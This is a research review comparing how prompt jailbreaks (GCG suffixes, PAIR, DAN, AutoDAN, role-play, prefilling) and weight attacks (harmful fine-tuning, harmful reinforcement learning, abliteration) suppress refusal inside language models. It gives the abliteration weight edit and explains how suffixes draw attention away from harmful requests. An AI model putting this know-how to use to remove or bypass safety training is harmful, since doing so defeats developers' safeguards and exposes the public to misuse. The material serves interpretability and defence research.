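# Do fine-tuning attacks and prompt jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way inside a language model?

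## What is being compared and what a shared mechanism would mean

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests. For example, when a user asks for help with a burglary, a model such as Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat answers "I cannot" and explains why. Attackers can get around this training by changing what the model reads, such as by adding a strange string of characters to the request or wrapping it in a story. If they can alter the model itself, they can also retrain it or edit its parameters directly until it stops refusing. Both kinds of attack make the model answer, but they may or may not change the same things inside it. The difference matters because a repair aimed at one internal component helps only against attacks that disable that component.

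### Refusal training and the residual stream

A language model begins as a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Developers then adapt it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. Preference training then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, or direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model using pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting refusals tend to open with similar words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They use the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the probabilities of the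 first few answer tokens.

Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, written h here. It holds 1,536 numbers in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one. Every layer reads h and adds to it twice. First an attention block brings in information from earlier positions (h ← h + Attention), then a feed-forward network processes each position separately (h ← h + MLP). After the last layer, a final matrix converts h into a score for every possible next token. Information flows only forwards along the text, so nothing in the answer can change the vectors already computed for the prompt.

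### The two families of attack

A prompt attack changes the model's input but not its weights. An adversarial suffix is a string that the attacker appends to a harmful request. The attacker finds it by optimisation, usually by maximising the probability that the answer opens with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". A role-play prompt wraps the request in a persona or a fiction. Prefilling puts the first words of the model's answer into the input, so that the model continues from them.

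A weight attack changes the model's parameters. Harmful fine-tuning is supervised training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful instruction after training on 10 examples. They also introduced identity-shifting fine-tuning, which gives the model an obedient persona without showing it any harmful answers, and this also took only 10 examples. Harmful reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers for being harmful. In *Token Buncher*'s experiments (2025), it got past most built-in safety training in fewer than 100 training steps. *Bait* (2026) describes harmful reinforcement learning as more destructive than supervised fine-tuning, because the model keeps its general abilities and can put them to harmful use.

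Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along one direction in the residual stream. It relies on the finding that refusal depends on this direction, and it uses no training examples of harmful answers.

### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded h at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

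r = (mean h on harmful prompts − mean h on harmless prompts), divided by its own length.

This gives one candidate direction per layer. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusal on a separate set of harmful prompts. The projection r·h is a single number that measures how strongly a prompt activates the direction.

Two interventions tested whether r affects refusal. The first removed r by subtracting the projection onto it, h′ = h − (r·h)r, at every layer and token. The second added r by raising the projection on a harmless prompt to its average level on harmful ones. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing r made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with r added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning.

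An attacker can make the removal permanent. If W is a matrix whose output a layer adds to the residual stream, replace it with

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W.

Since r has length one, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0, so the output of W′ has no component along r. Making the same edit to every matrix that writes to the stream (the token embeddings, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs) is called abliteration, and it makes the stream's projection on r zero for any input. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later said that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names.

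Removing one direction does not always eliminate refusals. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Arditi and colleagues did not know how the model computes r from the text of a request, or how it turns r into the words of a refusal. They also allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Most of the later disputes concern these open questions.

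### Objections to a single direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of directions formed by combining a few perpendicular basis vectors with non-negative weights. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as dimensions were added.

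Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism, and often do. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the averaged one, the averaged one also weakened in later layers. So they set a stricter test, "representational independence", under which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other is expressed at any layer. Some directions passed, and in Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that an attacked model answers harmfully) rose with each increase in the number of these directions removed together. With four or more removed, the rate was higher than when the averaged direction was removed. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, at least in that small model. A cone would also explain the refusals that survived in the replication above, but so would a badly chosen r.

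Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Adding any of them made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The effects of removal varied more. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories turned 87.1% of refused harmful prompts into non-refusals on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama 3 and 81.1% on Gemma 2, while removing single-category directions did so for between 0% and 73.5%. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break h into many rarely active features,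 and found a core of features common to the categories plus a tail of specialised ones.

The model also has structure upstream of r. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 model before and after extra safety training. They found one dominant direction that predicted refusal and smaller ones tied to features such as role-play and hypothetical narrative. In a prompt they wrote as an illustration, a mid-layer direction that responded to "imagine" and "fictional" had a small negative effect on the dominant direction later in the model (relevance −0.108, compared with +0.517 for the leading direction in the same layer). This is only one example, but it suggests how a fictional frame could lower r without acting on it directly.

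The objection most relevant to attacks is that r may combine two things: whether the model represents a request as harmful, and whether it is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They had noticed that deleting those formatting tokens made models refuse much less. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept were close to other harmful requests at the first position, but close to accepted harmless requests at the second. The difference of means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and in Llama 2 its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

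Adding either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse, so we cannot distinguish them by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked after each instruction whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word associated with refusal. The model still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction, but switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction. If the harmfulness direction merely pushed the model towards refusal, the answer would have stayed "No".

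Later work both supports and complicates the separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers, so whether a paper reports one direction or two can depend on the layer it examines. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in late ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. But only two of the four models it tested showed refusal that depends specifically on harm. A third responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

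Some researchers still treat r·h as a harmfulness score, as *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) does. This mostly works for plain requests, but it can be misleading under attack, because an attack may lower the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal.

### Tools for looking inside

Studies in this literature often use three methods. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer to show which next tokens that vector already makes likely. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and checks whether the second run then shows the first run's behaviour.

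A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and it may work poorly on prompts unlike those it was trained on. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe that gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.97 when they resembled its training set, but 0.49 when other people had worded them. Patching gives more direct evidence of causes but needs controls. When Kwon replaced the vector at the start of a prefilled answer with an average vector from harmful prompts, refusal came back 100% of the time. An average vector from harmless prompts had the same effect, because the patch had broken the model's continuation of the prefilled words.

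### Four ways to the same answer

In an example with invented numbers, a harmful prompt has a projection of 6 on r, a harmless one has a projection of 1, and the model refuses whenever the projection at the end of the prompt exceeds 3. Real models have no such sharp threshold. Here are four ways to make the example model comply with the harmful prompt.

| Attack | r·h on the harmful prompt | What fails | If an experimenter adds 6 along r at the prompt |
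|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | 1 | The new wording no longer activates r | Refuses |
| Abliteration | 0, as on every input | The weights cannot write along r | Refuses |
| Fine-tuning | 6 | Later layers no longer turn a high projection into a refusal | Complies |
| Prefilling | 6 | The attacker has already chosen the first words | Complies |

The fine-tuning row shows one of several possibilities. Training could just as well lower the projection itself, and only measurement can show which happens. The prefilling row is more certain because, as Kwon points out, the model computes the vectors over the prompt before it processes the prefilled words, so those vectors are identical with and without the prefill.

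All four attacks produce the same behaviour. Two attacks share a target if they disable the same internal component or feature, as the changed prompt and abliteration do by leaving r inactive. They share a route if they also reach that target through the same chain of causes, and these two don't. The changed prompt alters how the model processes the words but leaves every weight intact, so the plain request still projects 6. Abliteration stops the model from writing along r, whatever the words are. As an example of a shared route, suppose the changed prompt works by shifting the attention of three heads away from the harmful words, so that those heads stop writing along r. A fine-tuned model in which the same three heads don't attend to the harmful words of a plain request would have lost its refusals by the same route.

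Whether two attacks count as sharing a mechanism depends partly on how finely one divides the model. In the example, fine-tuning and prefilling both stop r from controlling the first words of the answer, so a coarse description could call the link between r and those words their shared target. A finer description would separate them, because fine-tuning breaks the link while prefilling only skips it. Without the prefilled text, the original model chooses its own first word and refuses, but the fine-tuned model still does not refuse.

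If two attacks share a target, the same quantity should decrease under both, on the same requests and at the same layer. This is harder to test for weight attacks, because training can move the direction itself. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to strengthen refusal and had to recompute their directions during training, because those taken from the original model became misaligned. A low projection on the original r may therefore mean that the feature has moved but still works. If the attacks also share a route, the same upstream components should change under both.

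Repair is a sharper test of whether the attacks share a mechanism. If both attacks act on the same target, restoring it should bring refusal back under both. Adding 6 along r does this in the table's first two rows but not in the other two. If both attacks act through the same route, restoring one upstream component, such as the three attention heads, should be enough to bring refusal back under both.

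Results from defences are harder to interpret. An alarm that goes off when r·h exceeds 3 would catch the fine-tuned model and the prefilled answer but miss the other two attacks. Training that restores the projection of disguised requests to 6 would stop the changed prompt, but abliteration would still set the projection to zero, even though the two attacks share a target. So when a defence against prompt attacks fails against weight attacks, the failure is evidence against a shared route but tells us little about whether the attacks share a target. Even the evidence against a shared route is weak if the attacker's training could have undone the defence.

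## Activation measurements on suffix and role-play prompts

A prompt attack doesn't change the weights, so whatever stops the refusal has to show up in the activations. Researchers can run the same harmful request with and without the attack and compare the activation vectors. Very different attacks seem to have much the same effect when researchers describe the change with a single direction, but measuring harmfulness and refusal separately, or looking at individual attention heads, reveals differences between the attacks. These results disagree partly because of the models and layers researchers chose, and partly because of what a difference of means picks up.

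### A suffix that draws attention away from the request

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the refusal direction r in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, then tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refused in three versions: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length to control for the effect of adding any text. They measured the cosine similarity between r and the residual stream h at the last token of the prompt. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random string, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to roughly the level of harmless instructions.

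They then looked for the components responsible. The residual stream is a running sum, so its projection on r is also a sum:

r·h = r·(token embedding) + Σ r·(output of each attention head) + Σ r·(output of each feed-forward network).

Arditi and colleagues scored each head by how much it wrote along r on harmful instructions, and picked the eight with the highest scores. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote far less along r than with a random suffix or none.

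The reason appears to be where the heads attend. At the last token, a head takes a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. The weights add up to one, so more attention to one part of the prompt means less for the rest. Suppose (with invented numbers) that with full attention the request would contribute 5 along r and the suffix nothing. A head that gives 80% of its attention to the request writes 4, and a head that gives it 20% writes 1. Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content, but that much of their attention moved to the adversarial suffix when it was present.

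On this account, the suffix captures attention, which causes the heads to write less along r, and this causes the model to comply. Only the last step has been tested by intervention, since removing r makes models comply, while the evidence for the earlier steps comes from measurements. A direct test would force the eight heads to attend to the request again and check whether the refusal came back. Arditi and colleagues also stress that they studied a single suffix on a single model. Chua and colleagues cite a later paper by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, *Universal jailbreak suffixes are strong attention hijackers* (2025), for the same general account, in which successful suffixes capture attention and suppress the refusal direction.

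Earlier, in 2023, Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes did not much change how a model represented the harmfulness of a request. Arditi and colleagues point out the contrast with their own finding but don't resolve it. A possible explanation is that suffixes lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal mostly in place.

### Four attacks and one feature

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, made a much broader claim: prompt attacks in general work by ablating the refusal feature, which is their version of r. They tested four attacks on three models, one of which was Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

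- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard method for finding adversarial suffixes
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies
- AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm
- a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people.

They applied each attack to 400 harmful requests, kept the prompts that worked, and computed the average shift that the attack caused at each layer:

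s = mean h on attacked requests − mean h on the same requests without the attack.

If an attack only reduced the projection on r, s would point exactly opposite to r and its cosine with −r would be 1. For all four attacks the cosine was well above chance, and a plot of the activations showed the alignment at every layer except the earliest. But in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, two random directions typically have a cosine below 0.02 in magnitude, so a shift could have a cosine well above chance and still be mostly in directions other than −r.

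The follow-up experiment is more informative, because it is an intervention. Yu and colleagues ran the successful attack prompts again, but replaced the projection on r with its average value c on the original harmful requests:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + c r.

Raising the projection back to its usual level was enough to sharply reduce the success rates of all four attacks, without reducing the quality of the models' text. This change would have had little effect if the attacks had left the projection at its usual level, so the attacks do lower it.

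This still doesn't prove that the attacks succeed because they lower r. Raising r also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it might restore refusal even if the attack worked through another mechanism and lowered r only as a side effect. Together with the ablation results, though, the case is fairly strong, because the attacks lower r, lowering r directly produces compliance, and raising it restores refusal. This evidence suggests that all four attacks work by lowering r, but they may lower it in different ways. Yu and colleagues did not trace which components lowered the projection. A suffix could reduce the model's attention to the harmful words, while a PAIR rewrite could simply contain fewer of them.

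### Jailbreak vectors that work across attacks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) started from the attacks instead of from a refusal direction. They collected 25 types of jailbreak, including personas, fictional framings, odd style rules, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked, they took the difference in h between requests with and without the jailbreak, measured in a middle layer at the end of the instruction, and called the average a jailbreak vector.

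The individual activation differences clustered by attack type, even for GCG, which gave every request its own meaningless suffix. In the two Vicuna models, attacks with similar content were also close together, with fictional framings in one group and style rules in another.

The vectors are also similar to one another. In the expanded conference version, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. They were much less similar to a vector for happiness and to one for translating the request into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak.

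Ball and colleagues tested whether the similarity affects behaviour by subtracting each vector from the residual stream while the model processed jailbreak prompts that had previously worked. Some of these prompts were of the vector's own type, but most were of other types. On the four models in the main analysis, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector. The vector built from GCG suffixes reduced it to zero on all three models for which they could build one. Random vectors of the same length left between 57% and 71% of the attacks working, so disruption alone explains some of the drop, but not most of it. In the 2024 experiments, adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect, producing success rates between 27% and 93%, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

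These results are causal and cover more kinds of attack than the experiments of Yu and colleagues. But subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered Qwen1.5 14B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points, so the vectors contain more than whatever disables refusal.

Ball and colleagues suspected that different jailbreaks all work by reducing perceived harmfulness. They computed a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, and found that successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' alignment with this vector in most models, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. Two of the attacks that reduced alignment most, one hiding the request among unrelated tasks and the other among poems, were not the most successful. A persona called "evil confidant" reduced it relatively little on Qwen and still worked about 96% of the time.

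The 2024 version describes its perspective as correlational and leaves open whether the drop in harmfulness caused the jailbreaks. The 2026 version adds a relevant experiment, which removes the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeats the subtraction with what remains. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still worked.

| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Vectors without the harmfulness component | Random vector |
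|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

(The table leaves out two Llama 3 models because their figures in the middle column are identical to the last digit, which may be a misprint.)

Ball and colleagues conclude that harmfulness suppression is the main shared mechanism but not the only one, since the reduced vectors still stopped many attacks. They compare the middle column with 100%, but the random vector is a fairer comparison. It makes the leftover effect look smaller on the Vicuna models, where the reduced vectors stopped only about 17 or 18 percentage points more of the attacks than the random vector did. On MPT 7B, the harmfulness component hardly mattered, so the attacks must share something else.

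Removing the harmfulness component also barely changed how similar the jailbreak vectors were. So on most of these models, much of this similarity is largely unrelated to the vectors' power to stop attacks. Some of it may arise simply because every jailbreak adds text and extra instructions to a request. Cosine similarity between attacks is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Three patterns on two axes

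In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately. They computed a direction for each using Zhao and colleagues' method, then plotted successful jailbreak prompts with these directions as axes. Most of their detailed results come from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are almost perpendicular.

They chose three attacks that work in visibly different ways. DAN ("do anything now") is a role-play prompt that gives the model a persona without rules. PAIR is the automatic rewriting method that Yu and colleagues also tested. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. Plain harmful prompts activated both directions and harmless prompts activated neither, while the attacks landed in different places:

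| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN | High | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmless request | Near zero | Near zero |

With DAN, the model still represents the request as harmful, but its activations do not shift toward refusal. CodeAttack prompts look like ordinary harmless ones on both axes. PAIR prompts have an even lower harmfulness projection than harmless prompts in nearly every layer. Chua and colleagues think this happens because PAIR rewrites requests to sound educational or safety-minded.

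The PAIR result fits poorly with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. On Llama, PAIR leaves that direction active, yet the model complies. Something else must determine the outcome in that case, perhaps the missing harmfulness signal or a competing push towards compliance.

Chua and colleagues also measured the two signals during the model's answers, using new directions computed from the first 32 tokens of its responses. The harmfulness direction was the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction the difference between refusals and harmful answers. During answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, both signals returned to about the level for plain harmful requests. With CodeAttack they rose only moderately. So the model's activations seem to represent the answer as harmful even when they did not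 represent the prompt that way.

According to Chua and colleagues, the signals return too late, after the model has already committed to complying. This fits with shallow alignment, but they infer it from the signals and the harmful outputs and did not test it by changing the timing. Their plot is also a poor guide to timing because it shows each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaks. An experiment could raise the refusal signal at different tokens of the answer, such as the third and the thirtieth, to find the point after which it no longer stops the model from complying.

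The three patterns are less distinct on Qwen-2.5-7B. CodeAttack again looks harmless, but DAN and PAIR both keep moderate to high values on both axes, with DAN closer to the plain harmful requests. If an attack can succeed while both values remain fairly high, suppression of these two directions can't be the whole explanation. The return of both signals is also harder to interpret on Qwen because its two response directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 on Llama, so a rise in one would also show up as a rise in the other.

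All of these results are projections, so they show where the activations lie but not what causes the compliance. Chua and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the cause. They trained a defence to tie the two directions together, and it moved DAN and PAIR prompts into the harmful region but left CodeAttack prompts among the harmless ones. They did not test GCG in this analysis because Arditi and colleagues had already studied it.

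### Attention heads for refusing and agreeing

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models to look for individual components that promote refusal or agreement. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a revised account that uses the same attacks and models, so the two papers are best counted as one study.

They gave each attention head a score based on how its output changes the probabilities of two words, such as "Sorry" and "Sure":

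score = (head's contribution to the score of "Sorry") − (its contribution to the score of "Sure").

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one head in layer 21 stood out for promoting refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 stood out for promoting agreement on harmless ones. The heads in the same positions had the same effects in Vicuna-7B. He and colleagues then measured both heads on jailbreak prompts, scaling the values so that the refusal head's is 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's is 1 on harmless ones.

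| Prompt | Refusal head, Llama-2-7B | Agreement head, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head, Vicuna-7B | Agreement head, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
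| CodeChameleon (request as code) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

In He et al.'s measurements on Llama-2-7B, the attacks affect the refusal and agreement heads differently. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at full strength but also activate the agreement head, so the two heads compete. DeepInception almost completely suppresses the refusal head. GPTFuzz weakens the refusal head but hardly activates the agreement head. AutoDAN activates both heads about as much as a plain harmful request does. These results don't support the paper's summary that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components.

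An attack's internal effect also seems to depend on the model. ReNeLLM reduces the refusal head to 0.38 in Llama-2-7B and to 0.04 in Llama-2-13B, but leaves it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B.

The answers AutoDAN produces help explain its numbers. For some jailbreak prompts, the model opens with a refusal and then complies in the same answer. He et al. traced one such AutoDAN example token by token. The refusal head was strongly active while the model apologised at the start, and its activity faded as the model turned to the harmful request. Chua et al. saw the reverse in DAN, where the refusal signal was low at the end of the prompt and rose during the answer. A measurement at the end of the prompt would therefore differ greatly between these two attacks, even though both lead to a harmful answer.

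He et al. also trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and applied them to the jailbreaks. In the early layers the probes classed most jailbreaks as harmless, but this isn't strong evidence because they only became highly accurate from about layer 10. In the last ten or so layers of Llama-2-7B, they still classed DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon as harmless, but classed PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful. The logit lens results were similar. DeepInception prompts produced words like "Sure" and "Here", while a PAIR example produced only refusal words. In a GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words, and "Sure" ranked higher in the final layers.

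Across prompts, the probe's harmless score correlated with the combined change in the two heads, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model. Neither this correlation nor the table involves an intervention. The scoring method also favours late layers, because it counts only a head's direct effect on the output words. An earlier head that writes along r for later layers to use would score low.

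Arditi and colleagues and He and colleagues may have reached different conclusions about suffixes because they chose attention heads differently. Arditi and colleagues chose heads in Qwen 1.8B that write along the refusal direction r, and the suffix suppressed them. He and colleagues chose a head in Llama-2-7B that directly promotes the word "Sorry", and GCG did not suppress it. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since the models and suffixes also differ, but they do show that a suffix can succeed without suppressing every important refusal head.

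### Whether the findings conflict

If r mixes harmfulness with refusal, an attack on either signal will reduce the projection on r, so the case for one mechanism and the case for several conflict less than they appear to.

Suppose harmfulness and refusal are perpendicular axes, and the model refuses whenever the two values add up to more than 8. The numbers are again invented.

| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal | Projection on r | Result |
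|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | Refuses |
| Persona attack | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | Complies |
| Rewriting attack | 0 | 6 | 4.2 | Complies |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

Here r points halfway between the refusal and harmfulness axes, so the projection onto r is the sum of the two values divided by √2. The persona attack moves the activations by −6 along the refusal axis, and the rewriting attack moves them by −6 along the harmfulness axis. These shifts are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with −r, so someone who measured only r would conclude that both attacks ablate the same feature.

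The interventions would not reveal the difference either. Restoring the projection to 8.5, as Yu and colleagues did, adds 3 to both values and makes the model refuse again under both attacks. Subtracting the persona attack's vector from the rewriting attack, as Ball and colleagues did with theirs, adds 6 to refusal and again brings the total to 12. Subtracting the rewriting attack's vector from the persona attack adds 6 to harmfulness and brings the total to 12 as well. Real models behave similarly, since adding either direction makes them refuse.

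The two jailbreak vectors in this example have a cosine of zero, while those of real attacks have cosines of 0.5 or 0.6, so real attacks may well share a component in addition to their separate ones. But the example shows that attacks that suppress different signals could still produce results like those of Yu and of Ball.

Where in the prompt a study measures activations also matters. Yu and colleagues read h at the last token of the user's turn, and Ball and colleagues at the end of the instruction. The 2024 version of Ball's paper identifies this position with the tag that closes the instruction, which is close to where other groups find the refusal signal. Because measuring there could mix refusal with harmfulness, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average over all the instruction's tokens. Harmfulness still dropped, but by less in every model except MPT 7B, so their "harmfulness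 vector" may have included some refusal.

The choice of layer also affects whether different jailbreaks can be told apart. Ball and colleagues built their vectors in middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly the same in those layers, so a study of them could hardly have distinguished DAN from PAIR.

PAIR is the best test of this explanation, because three of the groups studied it on Llama models. Yu and colleagues found that it lowers r, Chua and colleagues that it lowers harmfulness but leaves refusal active, and He and colleagues that it does not weaken the refusal head. These findings are consistent if the drop in r came mostly from harmfulness. He and colleagues also trained a probe that classed PAIR prompts as harmful, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the probe was probably detecting refusal. They applied it at the last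 token of the prompt, and two of the three versions they trained had directions that translated into words like "cannot" and "Sorry". Still, the groups used different Llama versions and different rewritten prompts, so this reading is plausible but not established.

Yu and colleagues and Ball and colleagues ran the interventions on attack prompts, and their results mostly favour a common mechanism. The evidence for several mechanisms consists of projections, head scores and correlations. Interventions would normally settle the question over evidence of that kind, but these ones change the refusal and harmfulness signals together. A more selective experiment would restore one signal at a time in a late layer, where their directions are separate. If Chua's patterns are causal, restoring refusal should stop DAN, while restoring harmfulness should have no effect because DAN never lowered it. For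 PAIR, restoring harmfulness should stop the attack and restoring refusal should have no effect.

For now, the most likely answer is that many prompt attacks weaken different parts of a combined signal on which refusal depends. Some also strengthen a competing signal towards agreement, as GCG and PAIR appear to do in Llama-2-7B. The comparison with weight attacks therefore depends on the prompt attack. A weight attack that removed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact would share a target with DAN on Llama-3.1-8B, but not with PAIR, which gets its answer while the refusal signal is still active.

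## A synthetic-data experiment on how prompts avoid the changes made by safety training

Companies rarely release a model as it was just before safety training, so it is hard to tell which changes to the weights make it refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, which let them subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it and study the difference. They found that successful prompt attacks leave this difference in place but barely activate it. An attack that changes the weights could instead remove or overpower the difference, but they did not test harmful fine-tuning.

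### An artificial language with forbidden combinations

A request such as "design a bike" combines an operation ("design") with an object ("a bike"). In the artificial language, two task tokens stand for the operation and 15 to 25 text tokens for the object. Each task token represents a fixed one-to-one substitution table. If the two tables are f₁ and f₂ and the text is T, the correct answer is f₁(f₂(T)). For example, if f₂ turns *a* into *b* and f₁ turns *b* into *d*, every *a* in the text becomes a *d* in the answer.

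The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that randomly expand a starting symbol into smaller parts until only text tokens remain. Jain and colleagues divided the symbols at the third level of this expansion into a mostly safe group and a mostly unsafe one. In the safety-training data, 8 of the 10 task tokens count as safe and 2 as unsafe for text that grows from the mostly safe group. For text from the other group, 2 count as safe and 8 as unsafe. Six of the tokens are safe with one kind of text and unsafe with the other, just as "design" is harmless with "bike" but not with "bomb". A request is unsafe if both of its task tokens are unsafe for its text.

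The model has six layers and about three million parameters. It first learned the grammar and the substitutions. Safety training then taught it to answer unsafe requests with a repeated "null" token, which stands for a refusal, and to keep answering safe ones. Jain and colleagues compared three methods, each at two learning rates:

- supervised safety fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred answer
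- unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts both probabilities relative to the model before safety training.

All six resulting models scored at least 99.6% for producing null tokens on unsafe requests and at least 98.6% for answering safe ones correctly.

### What safety training adds to the weights

Take one weight matrix W in a feed-forward network. Safety training changes it by

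ΔW = W_after − W_before,

so for an incoming activation vector a, the layer now computes

W_after a = W_before a + ΔW a.

Safety training adds the second term. A matrix's row space contains the input directions it responds to, and its null space contains the inputs it turns into zero. If a lies in the null space of ΔW, then ΔW a = 0, and the weight matrix gives the same output for a as it did before safety training.

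The null space that matters for the output is that of W_before's transpose, also called the left null space. It contains the directions perpendicular to every output W_before can produce. Jain and colleagues mean this null space when they describe safety training as sending unsafe inputs to the null space. The signal stays nonzero and goes in a direction that the old weights couldn't produce, which makes it easy for later layers to distinguish.

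For example, let a have two components, where a₂ measures how unsafe the combination is. Let W_before a = (a₁ + a₂, 0) and ΔW a = (0, 5a₂), and suppose later layers refuse when the output's second component is above 2.

| Request | a | W_before a | ΔW a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | Answers |
| Unsafe | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 5) | Refuses |
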